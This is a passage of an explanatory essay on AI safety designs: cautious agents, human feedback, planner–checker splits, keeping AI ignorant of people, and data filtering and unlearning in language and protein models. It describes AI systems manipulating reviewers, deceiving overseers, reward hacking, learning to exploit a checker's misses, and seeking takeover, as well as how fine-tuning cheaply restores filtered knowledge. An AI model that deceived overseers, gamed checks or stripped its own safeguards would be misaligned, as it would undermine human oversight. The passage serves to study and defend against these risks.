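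Even this agent can't avoid every unknown harm. The theorem requires that some model in the agent's collection can compute, from past actions and observations, whether the next action would bring about E, within the limits on computing time and memory that the designers set for the collection. If every model in the collection is too simple to tell E apart from ordinary events, none of them can predict that E in particular would lead to disaster.

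The theorem also treats disasters and breakthroughs alike, because nobody has told the agent which events are bad. There is a world model in which a new cure ends all reward, just as there is for a new poison. In the long run, the agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor while almost never needing to ask for help, and Cohen and Hutter can't say how long that takes. The agent does better than its mentor in one example, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

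No one can run the general version of this agent, because the calculations are intractable when the collection of models is large. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution. They cite experiments by Gaskett, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Treating the reward as incomplete evidence

Sometimes an agent can see what it is about to do but doesn't know whether people would object. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this case with the example of a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. Later it encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it.

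An ordinary robot takes the reward literally and may drive straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot treats the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and works out which other rewards would have led to equally good behaviour on her test maps. Those maps had no lava, so a reward that severely punishes lava would have worked just as well there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore counts both as likely and chooses a route that does well under the worst of the likely rewards, which takes it around the lava.

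In a harder version of the test, the robot had no lava detector. It saw each square of the map only as 50 numbers, and the typical numbers differed between types of ground. Lava covered 5% of the test maps. When Alice's reward was a simple function of the 50 numbers, the robot still mostly avoided the lava, because the unusual numbers left it uncertain about the reward there.

The robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it could label some lava squares as the target. The labels no longer showed that the ground was unusual, which removed much of the robot's reason to be careful. A method that avoids unfamiliar things works only if the agent can tell that they are unfamiliar.

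Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method needs a good initial guess about which rewards are possible, and it has to solve many planning problems, which is hard in complex environments. The designers must also choose what the robot compares its worst case with. If they use the robot's starting position, for example, it tends to stay there when unsure about everything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask Alice about the new terrain, which would take some of her time but could still let it reach the gold.

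### Getting the knowledge from people

A person who knows about a harm can give an agent that doesn't a penalty score for each plan, without explaining why. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that learns these penalties from feedback and then minimises them, as long as its task performance stays within a fixed distance, called the slack, of the best possible.

In the plant example, plans A to D produce 10, 9, 7 and 8 units of output and 8, 1, 0 and 12 units of pollution. Suppose the owners give the controller a penalty equal to each plan's pollution. With a slack of 0.5 units of output, only plan A is good enough, so the penalty changes nothing. With a slack of 1 the controller switches to B, and with a slack of 3 it switches to C. It can make these choices without a concept of pollution. Because the task comes first, Saisubramanian and colleagues don't recommend the method for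 harms that threaten safety.

The same feedback that teaches an agent which actions to avoid would also teach a hostile controller how to do harm. The controller could learn from the penalties that its owners mind plan D most, and choose D without knowing why they mind it.

People can also tell an agent which parts of the world it may change. In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds no such plan, it asks a person which features it may change. This limits the number of questions, but the agent can't lock or ask about a feature that is missing from its description of the world.

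People can prevent some harms without the agent learning anything. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across it. If the owner covers the rug, the robot can behave as before and do less damage. This approach, which the researchers call environment shaping, works when a person knows about the harm and can change the surroundings. It is unsuitable if the agent's behaviour changes often, because the owner would have to keep finding new things to protect.

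All of these methods rely on people noticing the harm. Feedback is also expensive to collect, and it may be biased or arrive late.

### An informed checker and an ignorant planner

Designers could also divide the work between two systems. Suppose the plant has a planner that knows only about output, and a checker that knows how much each plan pollutes and whose only job is to reject plans that emit more than 5 units. The planner proposes plan A, which the checker rejects, and then its next best plan, B, which the checker accepts. The plant ends up with the plan that an informed and careful controller would have chosen, even though the planner never learns about pollution.

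A checker that gains nothing from output has no reason to lie about pollution, unlike a controller that knows about the pollution and whose only goal is output. A hostile planner can't deliberately choose polluting plans at first, because it doesn't know which ones pollute. But if it remembers which plans the checker rejected, it can gradually learn which ones do harm.

The checker's mistakes matter more if the planner can keep trying. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of harmful plans, each mistake is independent, and the planner proposes one harmful plan after another. After 100 proposals, the probability that at least one has got through is

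1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a person takes over after three rejections, the probability is only about 3%. This can happen without the planner trying to deceive the checker, if it keeps proposing plans until the checker accepts one. If training then rewards accepted plans, the planner can learn to exploit whatever the checker misses, much as the programming models learned to exploit incomplete tests.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact penalty could be a signal to ask the designer for feedback. This may be more useful than making the penalty part of the planner's reward, because a large but harmless change would take some of the designer's attention but would not have to stop the agent from doing something useful. They also recommend testing a system in a series of increasingly realistic environments before deploying it. A system that trades financial assets, for example, can first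 run on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs.

Such tests can reveal only effects that the simulation includes or that someone thinks to measure. Likewise, a checker can't reject a plan for a consequence that its own world model omits. Separating the planner from the checker therefore helps with harms that somebody already understands, without requiring the planner to model them.

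### What would have protected the ozone layer

In 1930 nobody could have built a checker that knew about CFCs and ozone. A quantilizer that imitated refrigerator makers would have been unlikely to choose Freon 12, because none of them was using it yet. By 1950 it was an ordinary industrial product, and the quantilizer would have been at least as likely to choose it as any other common refrigerant that worked as well. The quantilizer's guarantee would still have held, but only because the refrigerator makers it was trusted to imitate were already doing the damage.

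Cohen and Hutter's agent would have hesitated over Freon in 1930 and might have asked its mentor. Any chemist of the time could have approved it on the basis of Midgley and Henne's tests. Cohen and Hutter's theorem makes an exception for events that the mentor causes, so it offers no protection if the mentor is as ignorant as the agent.

A company that refused every new compound, whatever its chemists advised, would not have put CFCs into the stratosphere. It would also have rejected any harmless new refrigerant, and its customers would have kept refrigerators that could poison them or catch fire.

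## Proposals to make AI safe by limiting what it knows

Quantilizers, mentors and checkers are all meant to make up for what an agent does not know. Some researchers have instead proposed keeping an AI system from learning certain things, so that it can't use them against anyone. Most of these proposals would limit what the system knows about people.

### Withholding information

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting", which means limiting an AI system's abilities, for instance by limiting the information it gets. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises his two main worries, that a system stunted enough to be safe may no longer be useful and that a strong system may infer a lot from very little information. The guide adds that stunting seems mostly a way to gain time, because somebody less careful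 can build a system without such limits.

One member of the reading group sketched a stunted service robot. A filter would monitor what the robot sees, hears and thinks, and would blur, replace or delete anything on a list of taboo subjects, including hurting people, lying, fire, weapons, computers and genetic engineering. The member thought such a robot would know too little about technology to be dangerous and would do its job very well. But a robot that barely knows about fire can't see why it shouldn't leave a towel on the stove. The filter would also hide much of what the robot needs to know to avoid hurting people.

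*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests adversarial blinding, mainly as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning. In a typical version of the method, one network learns the task while a second is trained to predict a forbidden variable, such as how the reward works, from the first network's internal activity. Training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. Ideally, the mutual information between the agent and the forbidden variable falls to zero, meaning that neither reveals anything about the other.

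A robot that does not know how its reward works would not plan to block its camera to get more reward. But it also wouldn't know to protect the camera from splashes, and if it happened to block the camera, trial-and-error training would still reinforce the behavior.

The same paper lists "variable indifference" as a separate idea. The agent may understand how its reward works or how people behave, but it is designed to optimise without trying to change either. According to the paper, designers would have to target what they care about in the world rather than an imperfect measurement of it.

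### Narrow systems and limited autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody should build AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which does not combine all three. One kind is capable but narrow and very controllable, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

Narrow systems are predictable in the kinds of things they do. Nobody can predict every move of a top chess program, but it generally won't do anything except play chess. A general system can surprise its makers with both its results and the kinds of things it does. Narrow systems can also be very useful. Aguirre gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

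But most of Aguirre's argument rests on limiting autonomy rather than knowledge. He would accept tools that are quite general and powerful, as long as people make the important decisions and each system comes with guaranteed limits on what it can do by itself. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, ideally a mathematical proof. Designers might prove, for instance, that a person can always shut the system down. None of this requires the system to be ignorant. He even suggests spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks, so that broad knowledge supports the narrow skill.

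Aguirre also acknowledges that narrowness has limits. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough to be safe. An expert virology system might be narrow and passive but still need stricter regulation than other narrow systems. Pushing a system very hard towards one of autonomy, generality or intelligence also tends to increase the other two.

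### An AI system that does not model minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a more specific restriction in a design called a behaviorist genie. A genie here is an advanced AI system that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie can understand material objects and technology in full detail, but it can represent minds only with approved models. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about people's inner mental states.

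According to *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, such a system could still achieve things that change the course of history, and the restriction might remove several dangers at once. These include deception and manipulation of the programmers, and "mindcrime", which means mistreating simulated people who are detailed enough to have experiences of their own.

Arbital also calls the restriction very severe. A genie that can't study minds can't use knowledge of them to work out what its users value or what they mean by a command. Its designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie, including how to make it accept correction.

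The restriction would also be hard to enforce. The designers would need a reliable way to detect whenever the system started to model a human, even while it was modelling something else that people had partly affected, such as a road, a forest or the price of copper. People could approve every new subject before the system was able to think about it, but if it tried to open a new subject every second, they would have 86,400 requests to check each day.

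The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised two objections in a comment on the article. First, he thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless they were very well coordinated and all other reasonable approaches had failed. Second, he found it hard to imagine a system that people could mostly control until it began to think about people. He thought that if a system became dangerous at that point, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

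The second objection is a good reason not to trust such a system, but it doesn't show that the restriction is useless. Builders may not know that their system has a deep fault, and the restriction could limit the damage until they find out.

### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, argued more broadly in 2019 for developing AI systems without human models. A human model is a part of a world model that predicts what people believe, want, approve of or do. Their main example is a model that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. That approval may differ from what the person would want after careful thought.

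Suppose an AI system designs a public transport network for a new city. Its builders test it on invented cities, where its designs look good and come with convincing arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no model of humans. A system that knows what reviewers find convincing may produce a design that suits the reviewers and not the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests. A high score is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

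To put invented numbers on this, suppose half of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers like, and 80% of its bad designs get through. The probability falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%

The reviewers are just as careful in both cases, but their approval is worth much less in the second because the system has adapted to it.

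Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models doesn't completely solve the problem. If reviewers reject a strange design, the builders will change the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose mistakes the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against a model of its reviewers, because it applies less often.

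A system without a model of humans would also make more unintentional mistakes. It might design a platform that is wide enough for the average number of passengers but dangerous when a crowd rushes for the last train. If ignorance of how people behave reduced the share of good designs from 50% to less than about 11%, an approved design would be less trustworthy than one from the system that can fool reviewers. So the audit argument works best for tasks that the system can do well without knowing much about people.

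### Bugs that reverse a system's knowledge

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about programming mistakes, which even developers with a correct theory of safe AI might make. For instance, they might accidentally build a system that pursues an objective without limit, or one whose objective has a plus sign where there should be a minus. A reversed sign would make a puzzle-solving system do badly at puzzles, but it would make a system designed to promote human wellbeing pursue misery.

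Something like this happened at OpenAI while its researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards low ratings. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty that helped keep the text natural, and the model continued to write fluently. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

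The system had been given information about what people object to so that it could avoid writing such things, but a small bug made it use that information to write them instead. A model without that information might have written something offensive by chance, but the bug couldn't have steered it toward the worst category on the list.

Bugs can also lead to manipulation. A system can hide its activity or break into a computer more easily if it can predict which mistakes people will make. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system with accurate models of humans is similar in design to one that successfully manipulates them. They also worry that if an AI system cares about people's values and has poor security, an outsider could manipulate it by threatening what those people care about.

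The claim about closeness is too strong for weak systems. Suppose a police department trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model contains information about people, but a single bug wouldn't make it plan a crime that detectives couldn't solve, because it can't plan anything. The argument applies only to systems that can already search through plans and use a human model in that search.

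### Accidents and deliberate cruelty

A system that knows nothing about people can't deceive them, but it also can't tell which of its designs would hurt them. Suppose it has to produce a cheap coolant and has no information about human bodies or behaviour. It can't choose a poison in order to kill people, but it also can't distinguish a poisonous coolant from a safe one unless the poison affects the price.

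*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests, as one way to limit side effects, that an agent understand everyone else, including humans, so that it can avoid harming their interests. An agent that did this fully would have the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant would rather leave out.

The best defense of limiting what an AI knows is that it rules out the worst outcomes. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that these outcomes depend on information in models of humans, however likely a catastrophe caused by bugs may be. A badly built system without such models might still kill everyone to make room for its machines, but it can't set out to torment people, because that requires knowing what people are and what makes them suffer.

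According to this reply, ignorance may still cause deaths that an informed and careful system would have avoided. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse torment is than death, and on how likely each is. Suppose ignorance raises the chance that everyone dies by accident from 5% to 10% and removes a 0.1% chance of lasting torment. The trade-off is then worthwhile only to someone who considers the torment more than 50 times as bad as everyone dying. This is a version of the earlier result that ignorance works best against harms that are rare, extreme and unlikely to happen unless someone deliberately causes them.

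It isn't clear that a system with almost the right values would be worse than one with values unrelated to people. A system that only wants to make paperclips might threaten to torture people if that got it more metal, whereas a system with a slightly wrong picture of human wellbeing might still have enough compassion to refrain. But the paperclip system could make an effective threat only if it knew what people fear. Protection against this danger would therefore come from the system's lack of knowledge about people, rather than from a goal that ignores them.

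Ignorance also doesn't rule out suffering as a by-product. It only prevents a system from choosing a plan because the plan causes suffering. For example, a system that needs land might take it from the people who farm it and leave them alive in miserable conditions, without knowing that they are miserable.

One compromise would be to give the system a fixed model of the physical conditions people need to stay healthy, and nothing about their minds. It could then predict that a chlorine leak would kill the people next door, but not which lie would persuade them to stay indoors. For a well-meaning system, this seems better than complete ignorance, but a hostile system could use the model to work out how to poison people. The model also wouldn't help a well-meaning system foresee a panic or a bank run, because those harms depend on what people believe.

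### Overseeing the system's reasoning

Garrabrant later changed his main reason for wanting to avoid human models, as he explained in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, published in 2021. He had mainly worried that a system that understands people might start to manipulate them, but now he worried more that overseers might be unable to detect the manipulation. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of serious work, people might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about humans. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system already thinking about humans was trying to help or manipulate them.

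A complete ban on human models would be easier to check than a ban on manipulation, because an overseer who found any reasoning about people could stop the system without judging what the reasoning was for.

Shah agreed that it is harder to oversee a system whose work comes close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic that people could do it. He also argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback during training. For example, a system needs to know little about people to work on physics but a great deal to work in marketing.

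Garrabrant pointed out that oversight also gives the system information about people. If people reward only correct results in physics, the system learns little about them. But if they also judge how it reached each result, their judgements show what they find reasonable or suspicious. Shah accepted this. He guessed, using numbers he said he was making up, that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but increase a marketing system's by only about 1%.

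Leaving out human models therefore carries its own risk. A system that learns only from results may develop ways of reasoning that are alien to people and that nobody corrected as it learned. Supervising how a system reasons makes it easier to guide, but also gives it information it could use to deceive its supervisors. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to study both.

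Shah's answer depended on how capable the system was. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than humans that worked only on science and engineering would be safer without human models, because it couldn't successfully deceive people. He was much more afraid of such a system if it became vastly smarter, because it might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about humans quickly enough to act against them. He had at least some hope that training would have taught the supervised system to help. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to use systems without human models forever.

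Shah had also questioned whether a system without human models could do enough to matter. People want only a tiny fraction of the things an AI system could do, and each bit of information about what they want halves the remaining possibilities. The most useful systems will be the ones that have the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly, which means that they understand people well. Marklund and colleagues' estimate also suggests that a very capable agent must know a lot about human preferences to avoid catastrophe.

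Garrabrant claimed only a small but not negligible chance that systems without human models could save the world. He had no firm plan, but mentioned using them to develop better brain scanning. Shah thought human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Both thought the approach without human models was unlikely to succeed, but Garrabrant didn't think any other plan was likely to work either.

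The oversight argument seems to be the strongest reason for leaving human models out completely, because a partial restriction gives overseers no clear boundary to check. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly concluded that designers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. The plant controller case gives this conclusion some support, because knowing only the worst plan helped the hostile version but not the careful one.

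### How knowledge of people leaks in

All these arguments assume that designers can keep a system ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even tasks that seem unrelated to people can reveal something about them. A transport network carries human passengers, so its specification has to contain information about them. A collection of puzzles can reveal something about whoever wrote it, especially if the puzzles stand in for problems that people care about.

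The physical world also contains evidence of what people want. An undamaged vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that everyone has taken care not to break it. Shah and colleagues have studied how an AI system could learn preferences from such clues. This ability would help a careful system, but it would also defeat an attempt to keep a system ignorant of those preferences.

Even the categories designers use to describe the world reflect human interests. Designers of an impact penalty, for example, must choose which changes count, and they usually choose according to what they value. But requiring a description with no trace of humans would be too strict, because the restriction is meant to prevent particular dangers, such as deception, and treating a vase as one object doesn't help anyone deceive.

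Some tasks give a system much less information than others. Go, for example, has a few fixed rules, and a program can learn it by playing against itself. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be far less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers have also tried to remove particular subjects from the text that language models learn from, but the remaining text still includes a great deal of writing by and about people.

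A capable system might also work out the missing knowledge by itself. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that the service robot's taboo on programming languages could work, because analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence. Similarly, a system that understands agents in general (anything that pursues goals) might try to outwit whoever controls its computer without knowing that the controller is human. Garrabrant found this general knowledge less worrying than knowledge of humans, but still dangerous, and he wasn't sure whether a very powerful system could do without it.

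Leaked knowledge is more likely to help a system exploit its reviewers' preferences than avoid harm. A system trained on approval gains from any clue about what reviewers like, but not from learning about a harm they don't notice. The transport planner might therefore learn that reviewers prefer designs with short written summaries long before it learns that passengers panic in crowded tunnels.

Trying to suppress a system's models of people can also make the remaining ones harder to find. If designers penalise every obvious sign of such modelling but the task still rewards knowledge of people, training may favour a system that stores this knowledge in a less recognisable form. In adversarial blinding, the second network would then fail to detect the knowledge while the first continued to use it. It would also no longer be easy to check whether a system was thinking about physics or about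 people, the distinction Garrabrant draws.

### Knowing people but not one's own effect on them

A system can also know a great deal about people without knowing its effects on them. Cohen and Hutter rely on this possibility in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider imitation learners, which predict what a human would do in a situation and then do it. They argue mainly that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they gained it. A system that took over and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.

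They then reply to an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky. According to this argument, making very good predictions may require the system to decide where to direct its attention, with the goal of predicting accurately. The part of the system that makes these decisions could achieve most goals best by first taking control of humanity and devoting all available resources to the goal, so it would try to do that.

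Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent and compare two models it might have of its own actions. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction, and nothing after that computation ends. In Model M, its choices change the state of a real computer on Earth, through which they can affect the rest of the world. Both models can contain detailed knowledge of people, because the system has to predict them, but only Model M includes a causal channel from the subagent's choices to people.

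Both models fit the past equally well, as long as the subagent's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation before the computation finished. Engineers design computers to work this way. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is much simpler, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will give Model M little weight. The subagent then sees no way to take over the world and has no reason to look for one.

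Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than knowledge of what the system's computer actually does. A system that understands Earth well enough to predict people would already have that knowledge, so one might object that Model M requires almost nothing extra. But to choose between actions, the subagent must also predict what would happen if it did something else. That requires rules for inserting an imagined action into the model of the computer, and the physics of Earth doesn't include such rules.

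Suppose that Model M takes 20 more bits to describe than Model N, and that the learner halves a model's initial probability for each additional bit. The learner then starts out favouring Model N by about a million to one. Observations that both models predict equally well leave these odds unchanged, however many there are. But if the learner made 20 independent observations to which Model M assigned twice the probability that Model N did, the two models would become equally probable.

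The argument is therefore strongest for a system that learns only from a fixed set of recordings. A system that acts in the world and sees the results will soon have evidence that its actions affect things outside its computer. Cohen and Hutter think people should worry about some other kinds of AI systems.

Cohen and Hutter's argument also depends on engineers having closed the hidden channels out of the computer, such as stray radio signals. Training could reinforce an accidental outside effect that the system doesn't model, as with Bird and Layzell's evolved radios, but only if that effect improved the predictions. Cohen and Hutter consider such accidents very unlikely in ordinary use.

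*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) contains a related result for an agent that works in a room, in separate episodes. A world model is benign, roughly, if its predictions for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have changed. If modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory, then with a strong enough penalty on memory, the agent will very likely end up using only benign models. The evidence for the assumption about memory is indirect. Among agents with above-median results on a set of standard tests, those in larger environments used more memory.

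A benign model can leave out the agent's effects on the outside world, so that the agent does not know about them. The model can also include these effects, as long as they never affect what the agent predicts. The agent can then foresee them but has no use for them. In both cases the agent has no reason to take over the world or to protect it.

Cohen and Hutter's subagent also can neither exploit nor avoid a consequence that its model leaves out. Suppose the system imitates an engineer, and a certain prediction would make a real pump explode. The subagent's model ends when the prediction is complete, so the explosion can't influence its choices, and it won't change the prediction to save anyone. Any caution has to come from the engineer. An accurate imitation closes a valve if she would have noticed the danger and closed it, but lets the pump explode if she would have missed the danger.

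## What happened when knowledge was removed from language models

Developers can test some of these arguments with language models. They first train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and refuse certain requests. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of a subject such as virology comes from the pretraining text, so developers can remove virology from that text, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two.

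These studies differ from the plant controller example in two ways. In most of them, the hostile party is a user and the model only supplies knowledge, so the model's ignorance prevents exploitation only if the user can't supply the missing knowledge. The models' knowledge also stays broad, because they lose one subject and keep nearly everything else, including a great deal about people.

Researchers can measure the potential for misuse fairly easily by asking questions about the missing subject. Avoidance is harder to measure, because it takes several abilities that don't always go together. Consider what a model might do with the fact that bleach and ammonia release a toxic gas when mixed:

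- It recognises the harm if it sees a recipe that combines the two and points out the danger.
- It refuses if it turns down somebody who asks how to make the gas.
- It avoids causing the harm unprompted if it writes a cleaning guide, with nobody having mentioned gas, and doesn't tell the reader to combine the two.

A model that has never read about this gas could still refuse every question about toxic gases if its developers trained it to. But it might still recommend the mixture in the cleaning guide.

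### How developers remove a subject

Data filtering removes documents on a subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats as follows:

1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the subject and listed key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
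3. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain unwanted content.
4. The researchers dropped the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, 8.42% of the main training set.

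A document filter keeps or drops a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. In one version, the model sees an unwanted token but is not trained to predict it. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model doesn't see it either.

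Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the subject. A standard method called RMU trains the model a little further on two sets of text. It pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, and trains the model to keep its activity unchanged on other text. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activity on unwanted text no longer resembles what it was before. Both methods take much less computation than training a new model, but they may only disrupt the model's use of the knowledge without removing it.

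### What the filtered models no longer knew

Many of these studies use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions from the same 2024 paper as RMU. The questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon maker would need. For example, one biology question is about the properties a bioterrorism agent needs to be effective.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% by chance. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

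"Deep Ignorance" describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), each trained on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. When tested on that subject with each possible answer presented separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining, lowered scores somewhat further. The researchers found no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

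*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a much smaller effect. After text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was removed from the pretraining data, the model's WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, the share of answers it knew fell from about 12% to 8%. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

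The Anthropic study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Its most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when the researchers added that classifier as a second check on the documents to be removed, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

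Companies disclose little about how they filter their models' training data. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weights model, which anyone can download and modify, mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity text, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies "don't really tell you anything".

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from language models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter token filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.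 Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine.

Filtering had more effect on larger models. Unfiltered models gain a lot of medical knowledge as they get larger, while filtered ones gain much less.

### A biology model without viruses

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They predict hidden parts of a protein, and researchers use them to estimate, for instance, whether a mutation will damage the protein. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data to make it harder to design dangerous viruses with the models.

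In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between the smallest and the largest model, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

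The protection varied by virus family. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered agreement by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The models seem to lose most on the viruses they would otherwise have understood best, since there is little knowledge to remove about families they understand poorly anyway.

Maiwald and colleagues did not test whether a filtered model could still flag a dangerous sequence, and they caution that their scores measure ability with viral proteins, not the power to do harm. But someone trying to make a virus fitter and someone trying to warn of a dangerous variant before it spreads both need to know which mutations the virus's proteins tolerate. A model that ranks such mutations badly would be less useful to both.

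### Whether the knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new text. Anyone who can download a model can do this, so it is a good test of whether a safeguard lasts.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, most of which fail within several hundred steps.

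Researchers also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models learned nothing new about these threats, but the models with circuit breaking quickly regained the ability to answer the questions. The articles could hardly have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the models.

This gives a practical way to tell ignorance from suppressed knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail similarly under 4-bit compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Compression adds no information about weapons, so if a model shows more knowledge of them afterwards, unlearning can't have erased that knowledge.

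Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU in their largest models by measuring how much medical text each one needed to reach the level of an unfiltered model. A model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as one with RMU, and models with the two kinds of token filter needed 3 and 13 times as much.

Someone willing to pay can quickly give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral knowledge of their largest protein model for less than 80 dollars of computing time. They estimate that a full fine-tuning run on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about 50 dollars, with suitable text already at hand.

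O'Brien and colleagues expect finding suitable text to be the harder part. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material may be harder to put together than this harmless substitute. The argument is weaker for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

A model can also regain some of the missing knowledge from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its agreement with experiments on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same data improved the unfiltered model by less, but it was still 0.091 ahead.

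O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the models' ignorance last longer by teaching them false facts. They had a language model insert errors into the documents on biological threats, then mixed the altered documents into the training data. This didn't clearly help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from the documents to guess better.

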